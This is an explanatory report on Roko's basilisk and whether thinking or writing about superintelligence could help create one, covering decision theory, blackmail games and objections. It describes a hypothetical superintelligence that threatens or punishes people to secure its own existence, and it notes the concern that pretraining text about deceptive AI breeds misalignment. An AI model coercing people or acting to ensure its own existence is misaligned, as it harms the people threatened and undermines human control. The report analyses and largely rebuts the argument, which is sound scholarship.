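# Could people bring a superintelligence into existence by reasoning and writing about it?

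## What exactly is the claim?

The claim is that people can help bring a superintelligence into existence by thinking, talking and writing about one. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill in dealing with other people among those fields, as well as creative work in science. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote this definition in their reference entry on the term. It would also cover a biological intellect, but the dispute here is about machines. No such machine exists today. A program that beats every human at chess or mathematics does not meet the definition while people still outdo it in other fields.

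The claim is that people could affect whether a superintelligence appears, when it appears, or what it is like by thinking and writing about it. This is trivially true of engineers, whose thinking contributes to the machines they build. The claim becomes interesting when it includes people who build nothing, such as novelists, forum commenters and philosophers who warn about superintelligence.

### How people have worded it

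The best-known versions of the claim go back to a July 2010 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A user named Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had imagined it but had not helped create it. Readers later called this argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum, replied angrily and deleted the post.

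A few months later, an anonymous editor added an account of the affair to RationalWiki, a website that criticises fringe beliefs. Simply knowing about the idea, the editor wrote, "makes it more likely of becoming true in the real world". The editor meant this as a report of what LessWrong's members believed, and had inferred it from Yudkowsky's reply, but most members who commented had rejected Roko's argument. The wording is also ambiguous, because the idea could "become true" if somebody builds the machine, or if a machine that somebody was going to build anyway turns out to be one that punishes.

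*Roko's basilisk*, a later RationalWiki article, instead says that knowing about the basilisk "opens you up to hypothetical punishment". That might affect the reader, but it would not change the machine's chances of existing. The article also describes the superintelligence in Roko's argument as "hypothetical, but inevitable". If it were inevitable, thinking about it could not make it more likely, and a frightened donor could at most make it arrive sooner. This reading fits the motive the article gives the machine, which would want its makers to finish as soon as possible because people die every day that it does not exist.

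David Auerbach brought the idea to a wide audience in July 2014 with an article in the online magazine Slate, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". His version applies only to people who have committed themselves to timeless decision theory, a rule for making choices that Yudkowsky proposed. For them, Auerbach wrote, "thinking about this sort of trade literally makes it more likely to happen". In the trade, the person helps bring the machine into existence and the machine spares the person. Auerbach is therefore saying that thinking about the blackmail makes the blackmail more likely, which affects the machine's existence only because the blackmail is supposed to produce helpers. He did not think the machine was likely to appear.

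The most explicit statement comes from a later LessWrong post, whose author argued that the basilisk may work on humans after all. The author asked whether there are arguments that future superintelligences and their potential creators would both predictably consider, and whether the creators' considering them would raise the probability that the superintelligences come to exist. This is a claim about creation, and a very large one, because the author took "probability" to mean the share of all possible worlds that contain such minds, not just the odds on this planet. The post's main evidence for a "yes" is that many people remain deeply disturbed by the basilisk even after hearing the objections. This shows that an argument can distress people, but not that they go on to build anything, which they would have to do to change the probability of creation.

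These wordings combine three predictions: that a machine will punish someone, that someone will give in to an imagined threat, and that someone will build the machine. A person could accept any one of them and deny the rest. The rest of this report is about the third, and discusses the threat only where it affects whether someone builds the machine.

### Three routes from an idea to a machine

An idea could lead to a machine in at least three ways, each with a different cause and a different effect.

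In the *incentive route*, which is Roko's, a person helps to create a superintelligence, with money or work, because they believe it would treat people according to whether they had helped. Somebody who joins an AI company because the machine might otherwise punish them is on this route. Joining in the hope that a superintelligence will cure cancer doesn't count, since the cure would reach people whether or not they had helped. The machine could in principle offer rewards instead of punishments, and the structure would be the same.

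This route raises two questions. The first is whether anybody has acted on such a belief. The second is whether the belief is correct, that is, whether a superintelligence would have any reason to treat people in this way. People often act on false beliefs, so showing that somebody acted on this one would not show that it is correct. AI safety researchers widely reject the argument that a future machine could give people a reason to act on it, and reading about the argument puts nobody in danger.

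In the *talk route*, what people say and publish about superintelligence changes what other people do. This includes forecasts, books, warnings, sales pitches and speeches to legislators. An investor reads that a superintelligence would be the most valuable product in history and puts money into a laboratory. A student reads that it would be the most dangerous and takes up AI research to make it safe. A minister hears that a rival country is close and funds a national programme. Each step is ordinary persuasion, so the route needs no threat and no unusual theory of choice.

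For the same reason, talk about superintelligence can also make it less likely to be built. The minister might draft a ban, and the investor might decide that the whole field sounds unhinged. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to show both that the talk had an effect and in which direction, and the direction may differ between countries and decades.

On the *training route*, a text changes how an AI model behaves because the model was trained on it. Most of today's leading AI systems are language models, programs that learn from text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. That writing includes stories about murderous computers and essays on how an AI might deceive its makers. The worry is that text about badly behaved AI could produce misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that depart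 from what the developers intend. A post could have this effect without persuading anyone, or even being read by a person, provided that a developer's software collected it.

Unlike the other routes, the training route could explain much more about a machine's character than about why the machine exists, because a company has to decide to train a model before any text can shape it. No present model is a superintelligence, so writing could shape one by this route only if its developers trained it on human writing in much the same way as present models, or if the habits of earlier models carried over into later ones.

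A single piece of writing can take all three routes. A forum post about a vengeful AI could frighten one reader into donating, give a journalist material for an article that an investor reads, and end up in a training set a few years later. Evidence about one route is not evidence about the others. Showing that a model picked up a habit from science fiction would not make Roko's argument sound, and refuting that argument would not change the investor's motives.

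### The idea of a machine and the machine

An idea of a machine that people have now can cause things to happen, but a machine that does not exist cannot. The rest of this report depends on that distinction.

When a couple who expect a child paint a bedroom yellow, the cause is their expectation, which they already had when they bought the paint. It would be natural to say that they painted the room "because of the baby", but strictly speaking the baby didn't cause it. If they were mistaken and no child was on the way, the room would be just as yellow. An expected thing cannot be the cause of something that would exist even if the expected thing never came.

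The same check works on superintelligence. If no one ever builds one, every donation, career and company that the idea inspired will still have happened. So when someone writes that the future machine is "reaching back" to bring itself about, or that it "wants" people to build it, the sentence can be tested only after it is restated as a claim that some people now hold a belief about a machine and act on it. Nick Land's word *hyperstition*, for a fiction or idea that becomes real because people circulate it, needs the same restatement, because Land described it in 1995 as a kind of time-travelling device. In plain terms, people pass on an idea and some of them later build what it describes, without anything travelling back in time.

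The translation loses nothing on the talk and training routes, since books, speeches and web pages all exist before the machines they may help to produce. It does lose something on the incentive route. Roko's argument needs the machine's future choice to matter to people now. Since no signal can travel back in time, its defenders appeal to acausal influence, a supposed link between two agents' choices that comes from each predicting the other, with no signal passing between them. Even if such links are possible, the human half of this one consists of a person's present prediction of the machine. Whether that prediction could be good enough to link the two choices is a question for decision theory.

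### How much the talk is supposed to do

People who agree about the route may still disagree about how much the idea contributes. The strongest version of the claim is that discussion is *sufficient*, so that once enough people discuss a superintelligence, one will follow. Hardly anyone would defend this if it were stated plainly, though loose phrases about an idea that "makes itself real" suggest it. Bostrom published his definition of superintelligence in 1997, and nearly three decades of discussion have not by themselves produced one. Somebody also has to make the chips, find the electricity and discover methods that work, and no amount of discussion will be enough if such methods don't exist.

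A more careful version is that talk *makes the difference*. Other things are needed too, but a superintelligence will exist if people talk about it and would not exist otherwise. The most modest version is that talk *contributes*. It slightly raises or lowers the chance of a superintelligence, changes when one arrives, or affects who builds it and what it is like.

Choosing between these versions requires the idea of a counterfactual contribution, which is the difference a cause makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a friend drives you to the station, and a bus would have got you there five minutes later. Your friend did get you to the station, but their counterfactual contribution was to get you there five minutes earlier. If your train left during those five minutes, the ride also made the difference between catching it and missing it.

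For a superintelligence, the comparison would be between the chance that somebody builds one this century and what that chance would have been if only engineers had ever written on the subject. If, to use made-up figures, the first is 60 per cent and the second is 58, the writing contributed two percentage points. If the second were 65, the contribution would be minus five, meaning that the writing had on balance made a superintelligence less likely. Nobody can observe the world without that writing, so all estimates of the second probability rest on comparison and argument.

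Even if a founder is right that a book about superintelligence inspired their company, the anecdote doesn't show that the book made superintelligence more likely. The founder might have started the company anyway, or a competitor might have filled the gap within a year. But writing that barely changes whether people build a superintelligence could still greatly affect when they build it or what it is like. If it brings the date forward by five years, the people trying to make superintelligence safe have five fewer years to do so.

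Forecasts add a complication because they can change what they describe. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people believe it and act on it. For example, if a rumour spreads that petrol stations will run dry by the weekend, drivers who would normally have waited may fill their tanks on Thursday and empty the pumps by Friday. A self-defeating prediction turns out false because people believe it and act to prevent it. If the radio warns of a long jam on the ring road at five o'clock, enough drivers may leave early or go another way to keep the traffic moving.

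A prediction is self-fulfilling only if it helps cause what it predicts. The petrol rumour was self-fulfilling because the petrol would have lasted without it, whereas an astronomer's forecast does not cause an eclipse. Predictions of superintelligence could turn out to resemble the petrol case, the traffic case or the eclipse case. Much depends on who believes them, since the belief that a superintelligence is coming may prompt one person to invest in it and another to try to outlaw it.

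## How could a machine that does not yet exist give people a reason to build it?

The incentive route depends on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. A machine that does not exist cannot send a threat or sign a contract, so Roko relied on a family of decision theories that allow for acausal influence between agents who predict each other. Many AI safety researchers who reject his argument still take those theories seriously.

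### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each choose, without talking to the other, whether to cooperate or defect. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, uses these payoffs in its entry on the basilisk:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | You get $0, the other gets $15 |
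| **You defect** | You get $15, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. The copy sits in another room, faces the same choice and thinks about it the same way, so it will do whatever you do. You both know this.

Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act whose physical effects are best. People who follow it reason that nothing they do in one room can change what happens in the other. Let *p* be the chance that the copy cooperates. Cooperating then pays 10*p* dollars on average, and defecting pays 15*p* + (1 − *p*), or 14*p* + 1. Defecting is therefore better by 4*p* + 1 dollars, which is positive whatever *p* is. So they defect, their copies defect for the same reason, and everyone leaves with $1. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, go through the same calculation with smaller payoffs and argue that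 it goes wrong by holding the copy's choice fixed while varying your own. Since the two choices must match, the $15 and $0 payoffs were never available, and the only possible outcomes were $10 each and $1 each.

Logical decision theories take this into account. An agent following one chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was an early example, followed by the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third. An agent following this third theory treats its choice as the answer to a calculation that both players are doing, so either both cooperate or both defect. The agent does better if both cooperate, so it cooperates.

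Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure the other will display the same answer for that sum, although neither affects the other. They call this relationship *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that the behaviour of two physical systems depends on the same function, which both compute.

If the other player makes the same choice as you only nine times out of ten, cooperating still pays $9 on average, while defecting pays $2.40. With these payoffs, cooperating pays more on average once the chance of a match passes 62.5 per cent. Douglas Hofstadter used the name *superrationality* for cooperating with a player who reasons enough like you. Caspar Oesterheld has extended the idea to civilisations too far apart in the universe to ever exchange a signal. Each might take the other's values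 into account because it expects the other to do the same. Acausal influence is the same idea, and it doesn't require a threat.

But correlation alone does not make one choice depend on another in the required sense. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and die of cancer. Smokers there die more often than other people, yet quitting would save nobody. An agent who follows functional decision theory therefore smokes, because the lesion contains no model of how the agent decides. For one choice to depend on another, both agents must run the same reasoning, or one must work out what the other will do, so a vague resemblance between someone's idea of a machine and the machine itself would not count.

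### From a copy to a prediction

Nobody is an exact copy of a superintelligence, so Roko's argument needs a case in which one agent only predicts the other. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. Before you arrived, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

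People who follow causal decision theory take both boxes, because the money is already in place and their choice cannot change that. They usually find the closed box empty and average $11,000, while people who take only the closed box average $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor's accurate model of you to a twin of you inside her head. They take only the closed box, for the same reason that they would cooperate with a twin.

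Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Many decision theorists would take both boxes and would defect even against a perfect copy of themselves. They admit that people like them end up poorer, but say that the predictor has set up a game that rewards irrational people. They argue that a predictor could also enrich anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that this would not make it a sensible way to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a predictor would reward people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards them only for what it predicts they will do, and anyone can take just one box.

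The logical theories also lack a central part. To use one, an agent has to consider what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how to do that. Anyone who rejects these theories can reject Roko's argument at once, because the strongest version of the argument assumes them.

### Alice and Bob

The Alignment Forum's entry explains the next step with a story about two agents, Alice and Bob, who live at different times. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. He does not exist yet when she decides, so he cannot ask her for the money. But Alice knows exactly how Bob will make decisions, as if she had already read his program, so she can work out what he would demand and what he would do if she refused.

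This is Newcomb's problem with the human as the predictor. Alice moves first, and she leaves the money only if she predicts that Bob will carry out his policy. Bob moves later, when the money is either there or not. He gives something up by carrying out the policy, just as you give up $1,000 by leaving the clear box behind.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he sees that Alice has already made her choice and that treating her badly now would waste effort. Alice can foresee this, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he treats his decision as settling both what he does now and what Alice found when she worked out what he would do. On that view, he got the money because he is an agent who carries out the policy. Alice, like the couple who painted the bedroom yellow, acts only on what she expects.

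The entry gives both characters a logical decision theory, but only Bob seems to need one. If Bob will treat Alice according to whether she paid, paying has good physical effects for her, so a follower of causal decision theory would pay too. If that is right, Auerbach was wrong to say that only followers of timeless decision theory are in danger.

Several things have to be true for Bob to get his money.

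Alice's knowledge of Bob has to be accurate, at least about this one decision. If she is only guessing, she will make the same guess whatever Bob later decides, and he gains nothing by doing what she guessed. Bob also has to know that her prediction was reliable, because otherwise he has no reason to expect it to match his decision. Even friendly cooperation under timeless decision theory has a similar requirement, since both players must follow the theory and know that they both do.

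Alice also has to think it likely enough that Bob will exist. Suppose paying costs her $1,000 and she would give $5,000 to avoid what Bob would otherwise do. She then has a reason to pay only if she thinks the chance that he will exist and carry out his policy is above one in five. This threshold is the cost of helping divided by the loss, so a storyteller can lower it to one in a million by making the loss a million times the cost. Versions of the argument that treat the machine as unlikely depend on making the loss very large relative to the cost.

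Alice must also believe that Bob will exist even if she refuses. If he could exist only with her money, she could keep it and never meet him. In the simple story, Bob wants her money and his existence is not in question. This belief matters much more when the help consists of building Bob. Someone who is sure that others will build the machine has a reason to fear refusing, but her help can do little more than make it arrive sooner. If everybody refused, there would be no machine and no penalty. The incentive therefore works best on people who each expect the others to give in.

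If Alice has refused, Bob must carry out his threat even though he knows that it failed and that carrying it out cannot change her choice. People handle such cases by binding themselves in advance, as when a company signs a contract with a penalty clause. Bob cannot do that, because he does not exist until after Alice has chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent who follows functional decision theory does not need to bind itself, since it can act at any moment as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. Roko's argument therefore needs a logical decision theory to take the place of the commitment Bob could not make in advance.

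Finally, Bob must be able to do something that matters to Alice. This is simple if she is still alive. If she has died, the usual suggestion is that a superintelligence could simulate her. For this to matter to Alice, she must regard whatever happens to the simulation as happening to herself. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* points out that the threat means nothing to people who do not see simulations that way, so the machine would have no reason to carry it out against them.

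Much of the case against Roko's argument depends on whether Alice would do better to be someone who never gives in to threats.

### Roko's post of July 2010

Roko put a benevolent superintelligence in Bob's place. *Roko's basilisk* dates his post to 23 July 2010, the day after he wrote another post on how much a conscientious altruist ought to give. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article that treats such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion, dates Yudkowsky's angry reply to 24 July, which is consistent with that date. The file name of the screenshot it cites gives the month as June, which looks like a mistake.

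Roko's post considered a superintelligence designed to preserve human values, which Yudkowsky's organisation (then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) hoped to see. One proposal was to have the machine pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if their moral views had developed further. Roko asked what such a machine would do if it also reasoned as timeless decision theory describes.

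Roko's answer starts from the assumption that the machine would be benevolent. More than 150,000 people die every day, so donations that made a benevolent superintelligence arrive even one day sooner could do enormous good. The machine would therefore have a reason to want people in its past to have given more. If it could influence them in the way that Bob influences Alice, it would also have a reason to be the kind of machine that penalises those who held back. On a simple count of gains and losses, harm to a small number of donors would matter very little compared with so many lives, and Roko called the penalty "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

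Roko wrote that the machine "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers that could destroy humanity or ruin its future) but gave less than all of their disposable income. He imagined that it might punish the less generous half of the people already trying to reduce those risks, while people who had ignored the subject would enjoy the machine's benefits.

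A policy can influence only someone who predicts it. A person who has never thought about the machine would behave the same way whatever its policy was, so the machine would gain nothing by penalising them. Someone who has thought about the argument in detail is closer to Alice's position, and Roko suggested that such people would be the particular targets. He added that if a person gave more to escape the penalty, the machine would be "even more likely to want to punish" them, since they had shown that the threat worked. This is why the argument got a reputation for being harmful to know. But it holds only if the reader can predict the machine, and thinking hard about a machine is much weaker grounds for predicting it than having read its program.

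Roko also offered his fellow donors a way out, which gave the post its title, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving any winnings to the cause. The ticket would win in some branch, and Roko thought this would satisfy the machine.

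His larger conclusion was that nobody should build such a machine. He thought an AI built to serve human values would betray them if it punished the people who had tried hardest to help. In the comments he proposed changing the institute's plan to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk [existential risk] reducers". He was using Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory to argue against coherent extrapolated volition, which was also Yudkowsky's idea.

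Many later accounts got Roko's purpose backwards. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, RationalWiki's editors thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's programme when he was criticising it. Their article does mention that he wanted to expose a flaw in the plan, but its opening summary still describes the basilisk as pressing people to fund the development of such machines.

Anyone who accepted everything in Roko's post, including the conclusion, would have a reason to stop this kind of machine from being built. They would have a reason to help only if they also believed that nobody could stop it. The help Roko had in mind was money for reducing existential risk, which was supposed to raise the chance that a superintelligence would turn out well. Even if the incentive had worked exactly as he described, it might have changed which superintelligence people built without making them any more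 likely to build one.

### The version without a benevolent machine

Later writers dropped the assumption that the machine has good intentions. A machine with almost any goal has some reason to favour its own existence, because it cannot pursue the goal unless it exists. If that is enough to give it a motive, choosing different values for the machine, as Roko recommended, no longer solves the problem.

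The fullest statement of this version is in the later LessWrong post on whether some arguments would occur both to superintelligences and to their potential creators. Its author tried to make the argument work without Alice's detailed knowledge of Bob. No human can predict everything a superintelligence would think, but the author held that no one needs to, because nearly all of it is irrelevant to the one decision that matters. The relevant part is a short argument about whether a superintelligence would gain by penalising people who did not help create it. A human can follow that argument, and a superintelligence thinking about its makers would presumably find it too.

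If people and the machine work through the same argument correctly, they will reach the same conclusion, like the two calculators. Suppose the argument implies that the machine would carry out the penalty. People who work through it correctly will then expect the penalty, and some of them will help to build the machine. The machine will reach the same conclusion and act as they expected. The argument serves the same purpose as Bob's program in the earlier story.

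A machine that is already running cannot make its own existence more likely, so the author counted the gain across all possible worlds. If the argument ends in yes, then in more of those worlds somebody will build a machine that contains it. The machine's policy is supposed to produce this gain even though it changes nothing in the world where the machine carries it out. A machine would have to care about the total across worlds to have a reason to follow the policy. One that cared only about its own world would have no more reason to follow through than a Bob who uses causal decision theory.

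The author also reversed Roko's conclusion and so completed the incentive route, arguing that a person who could not rule the machine out would be rational to help speed up AI development. That step relies on a loss so large that even a very small probability is enough to justify helping. The post's example uses 0.1 per cent.

Two reasoners can share an argument without sharing its conclusion, though. The author conceded that "no" might confirm itself just as well as "yes". If the argument ends in "no", people who work through it correctly will expect no penalty and have no reason to help, and a machine that reasons the same way will have no reason to penalise them. Both answers are consistent, so something else has to decide between them. The author cited people's distress as evidence for "yes", but it cannot decide the matter, because distressed people may be expecting the wrong thing.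 The author also accepted that the machine might follow the whole argument as an exercise and then set it aside. On a logical decision theory, if the machine could do that, the people who had found the argument convincing would have made a mistake.

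## Why do most AI safety researchers reject that argument?

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers about Roko's argument, so the claim that most of them reject it rests on what they and their readers have written. The closest substitute is a 2016 poll of LessWrong's current and former readers, rather than of researchers, in which respondents were asked whether the argument was correct. Of the 1,469 people who answered, 1,055 (72 per cent) said no and 75 (5 per cent) said yes, though eight of those 75 also said they did not know what the basilisk was. The other 339 said the argument was correct but its conclusions did not apply for other reasons.

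Written accounts are consistent with the poll. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post that corrects press accounts of the affair, reports that other users promptly rejected Roko's points. The Alignment Forum's entry says that scepticism has only grown since, and quotes Gwern, a long-standing member, who saw only a few people taking the idea very seriously.

Some commenters under the LessWrong post thought this account was incomplete. One said that hardly anyone accepted the argument as Roko wrote it, but that many users found something like it plausible, including Yudkowsky, who banned the topic for years. Another said they would be surprised if Yudkowsky thought there was even a 5 per cent chance that a quick fix would make the argument work on humans. Yudkowsky says he never believed Roko was right, but he feared that some unknown variant might work and saw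 no benefit to anyone in reading about it. A person can reject an argument and still suspect that someone could fix it, and some objections to Roko's argument leave more room for a fix than others.

### Punishing people cannot change what they did

Once built, the machine would gain nothing by punishing people for a choice they had already made. Commenters on LessWrong made this objection in 2010. Yudkowsky called it the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk in a 2014 Reddit discussion, which the Alignment Forum's entry reproduces.

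Punishing people might take very few of a superintelligence's resources. The later LessWrong post, which argued that frightened people should speed up AI development, suggested that the machine could use even fewer by punishing people in only a small, random share of the worlds where it exists. But the machine would have no reason to spend any resources on punishment if it gained nothing from it.

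Yudkowsky pointed out that the objection assumes the machine reasons causally. A machine that follows a logical decision theory might still treat punishment as part of a policy that its makers foresaw.

A superintelligence might not apply such a theory to its makers. If it starts out reasoning causally, it would have a good reason to change itself, because other agents will try to predict it and it would gain from being known to keep its word. But as a LessWrong user told the later post's author, that reason covers only predictions made after the change. A machine that changes itself on Tuesday cannot affect what people predicted on Monday. It would keep its promises to agents it met later but have no interest in punishing its makers.

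The author resorted to counting the machine's gains across all possible worlds, which a machine that reasons causally would not do. The objection therefore defeats Roko's argument for any machine that reasons causally, or that began by doing so and then improved itself for causal reasons. It does not apply to a machine that followed a logical decision theory from the start.

### A bluff would be cheaper

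Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that even that machine would prefer to get people's help without punishing anyone. If it could influence people at all, it would want them to believe the threat, but it would then not bother to carry it out. Players in a prisoner's dilemma are similarly tempted to betray a partner who cooperates. Two followers of timeless decision theory can resist that temptation only because each knows the other well enough to predict a betrayal.

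A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* imagined a blackmailer with five demands. The blackmailer cooperates by punishing the victim in proportion to the number of demands refused, and defects by scaring the victim into meeting as many demands as possible and then not carrying out the punishment. The blackmailer always does better by defecting, so knowing that a machine follows timeless decision theory is not enough to make its threat believable.

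Another commenter thought this contradicted the set-up. A machine that plans to bluff is like a person who hopes to convince the predictor in Newcomb's problem that she will take one box, and then takes both. Roko's argument assumes a machine that would take one box. But agents who follow logical decision theory take one box because the predictor is accurate. If the predictor relied on star signs, they would take both boxes, since their choice would be unrelated to the contents. So the machine would give up bluffing only if people were good at predicting it.

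A superintelligence could perhaps fool anybody into believing its threats once it existed, but the people it needs to fool live earlier. It cannot send them anything, so they have only their own reasoning to go on. If they conclude that bluffing would take fewer resources than punishing them, they have no reason to believe the threat, and the bluff fails too. The threat can influence only people who can tell a machine that would punish them from one that only wants them to believe it would.

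### Nobody can predict the machine well enough

Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to arrange it. Alice could be blackmailed because she had, in effect, read Bob's program, but nobody has designed the superintelligence, so there is no program to read.

People without that knowledge can only guess what the machine will do. They might be right by luck, but their guess gives the machine no reason to do what they expect. If 30 out of every 100 people who hear the argument come to expect punishment, the same 30 would expect it from a machine that never punished anyone.

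The best-developed reply is the later post's claim that a simple model of the machine is enough, because this one decision depends only on a short argument. Friendly acausal cooperation must also work with little knowledge, since nobody who hopes to cooperate with a distant civilisation knows it in any detail.

People can sometimes predict much cleverer agents using simple models. A beginner at chess cannot foresee a grandmaster's strategy, but he can usually predict that she will capture an undefended queen, because he knows the rules and knows that she wants to win. The short argument about punishment, by contrast, supports no prediction until someone specifies which decision theory the machine follows, whether it cares about worlds other than its own, how people respond to threats, and whether its makers built it never to punish anyone. Changing any one of these details can change the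 prediction from "punish" to "do not punish".

A harder reply to answer is that even a very weak link between people's predictions and the machine could matter. In the discussion under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, one participant argued that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can be rational even if it only lowers the other player's chance of defecting from 100 per cent to 99, if the stakes are high enough. If punishing people takes a superintelligence almost no resources, it might act on a far weaker link than that. But a weak link could also work against the machine, because people who dimly foresee its cruelty may try to stop it instead of helping. Punishment would benefit the machine only if the help it gained by frightening people outweighed the resistance it provoked. The difficulty of prediction therefore makes the argument very unlikely to work, but doesn't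 prove that it can't.

To predict the machine well, a person would need to know much of its design. That person would probably be one of its designers, late in the project, rather than an ordinary reader of a forum post. A designer who could foresee that the machine would punish people could also change it.

### Someone who refuses is not worth threatening

Yudkowsky and Soares analyze a case they call *mechanical blackmail*, adapted from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She does not want to ruin herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The program notifies the victim by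 letter. Should the victim pay?

A victim who reasons causally pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, and so sends the victim a letter. An agent who follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if her way of deciding led her to refuse such letters. The blackmailer would have predicted her refusal and would not have run the program or sent a letter. She therefore refuses, because she would lose nothing by refusing and $1,000 by paying.

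The result survives some error. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse. Someone with a policy of refusing then receives a letter nine times in 10,000 and loses $1,000,000 each time, which is $900 on average. Someone with a policy of paying always gets a letter and always loses $1,000, so refusing is still better by $100. The two policies cost the same when the error rate is 0.1 per cent, and above that rate the theory recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011 per cent, which looks like a slip for 0.11, since at 0.011 per cent refusing would cost only $110.)

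These numbers do not apply directly to Roko's machine, because the break-even error rate is the size of the demand divided by the size of the damage. If the threatened harm is a billion times worse than the burden of helping, refusing is the better policy only if it leads to punishment in fewer than one in a billion cases. The blackmailer's side of the calculation still applies. Threatening someone who would refuse gains the blackmailer nothing, and carrying out the threat leaves it worse off.

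Refusal can also be a matter of probability. In the ultimatum game, two players can share $10 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. Yudkowsky regards $5 each as fair. If the other player demands $6 and threatens to reject anything less, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. At 83 per cent, she would receive 0.83 × $6, or $4.98 on average, two cents less than if she had asked for half. Yudkowsky's own average would fall to $3.32, but he accepts that loss to remove the incentive to demand more than half. Under the same rule, he would agree to a demand for $8 with a probability just under 5/8.

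He gave this example in a discussion of *commitment races*, in which each side hurries to commit first so that the other has to give way. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* had raised the same worry about Roko's machine. Alice can commit to ignoring threats, but that does her no good if Bob has committed to ignoring her commitment. If Alice can predict that Bob will be like this, he has in effect committed before he is born. Yudkowsky answers that such races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet somebody who seems committed. His own rule for the $6 demand does not depend on when the other player committed, so she gains nothing by committing earlier.

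Roko's machine should fare worse under this rule than the player who demands $6. She could have had $5 by making a fair offer, but the machine offers nothing in exchange for what it demands. People would have to give in with a probability of about zero to keep the machine from gaining by its threat.

People often give in to threats, which weakens this argument. The commenter who worried about commitment races also doubted that humans can reliably bind themselves. Others replied that people use rough rules such as "never pay a blackmailer", and that the desire for revenge works like a commitment because it makes people retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. These tendencies would protect some people but not everyone, and if enough others would give in, a machine might still gain from threatening a large group. If people generally refused, the machine would have no motive to threaten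 them, but nothing guarantees that they would refuse.

### What if functional decision theory is wrong?

The case for refusing a blackmailer after the letter has arrived relies on functional decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented this theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, but the theory still has prominent critics.

Decision theorists have long accepted that a person can sometimes be better off irrational. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out and is thinking of blackmailing him. Donald would benefit from being known as someone who would refuse and expose Stormy, whatever the consequences for him. But it does not follow that refusing would be rational once she has blackmailed him. Schwarz assumes that Stormy predicts well but not perfectly, so someone who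 follows functional decision theory could still be blackmailed, and would then do worse than someone who pays.

MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, made the related complaint that the theory can require an agent to choose the worse option, even when she knows exactly what each option will bring, because of what would have happened in situations that never arose. For example, in mechanical blackmail with an error rate of 0.09 per cent, the theory requires an agent who is holding the letter to refuse to pay $1,000, even though refusing will cost her $1,000,000. MacAskill also objected that there is no sharp fact about whether two systems are running the same decision procedure.

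Defenders of the theory answer that someone who refuses rarely gets a letter, so judging the policy only by the case where one arrives ignores the cases where the policy prevented it. Some add that a person reading the letter cannot tell whether she is the real victim or the version of her that the blackmailer imagines when predicting her response. If she is the imagined version, refusing prevents the blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that refusing after the letter has arrived is an odd recommendation.

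This dispute does little to help Roko's argument. If causal decision theory is correct, the argument fails at the first objection. If functional decision theory is correct, people have good reason to be the kind of agents who refuse to give in to threats. MacAskill's point about decision procedures would damage the argument directly, because Roko's argument relies on there being a fact about which procedure an agent follows. The argument would fare best if the machine followed a logical decision theory while humans reasoned causally and gave in to its threat. That is possible in principle, but those humans would still have to predict the machine.

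### Other machines might demand the opposite

Roko's argument deals with one machine at a time, but people could build many different ones, and some might punish what others reward. For example, one machine might penalise people who helped its rival, and another might penalise people who gave in to blackmail, in order to discourage it. In 2010 Yudkowsky proposed a gentler remedy, in which a friendly superintelligence would cancel out whatever the blackmail had achieved, so that nobody would have a motive to try it.

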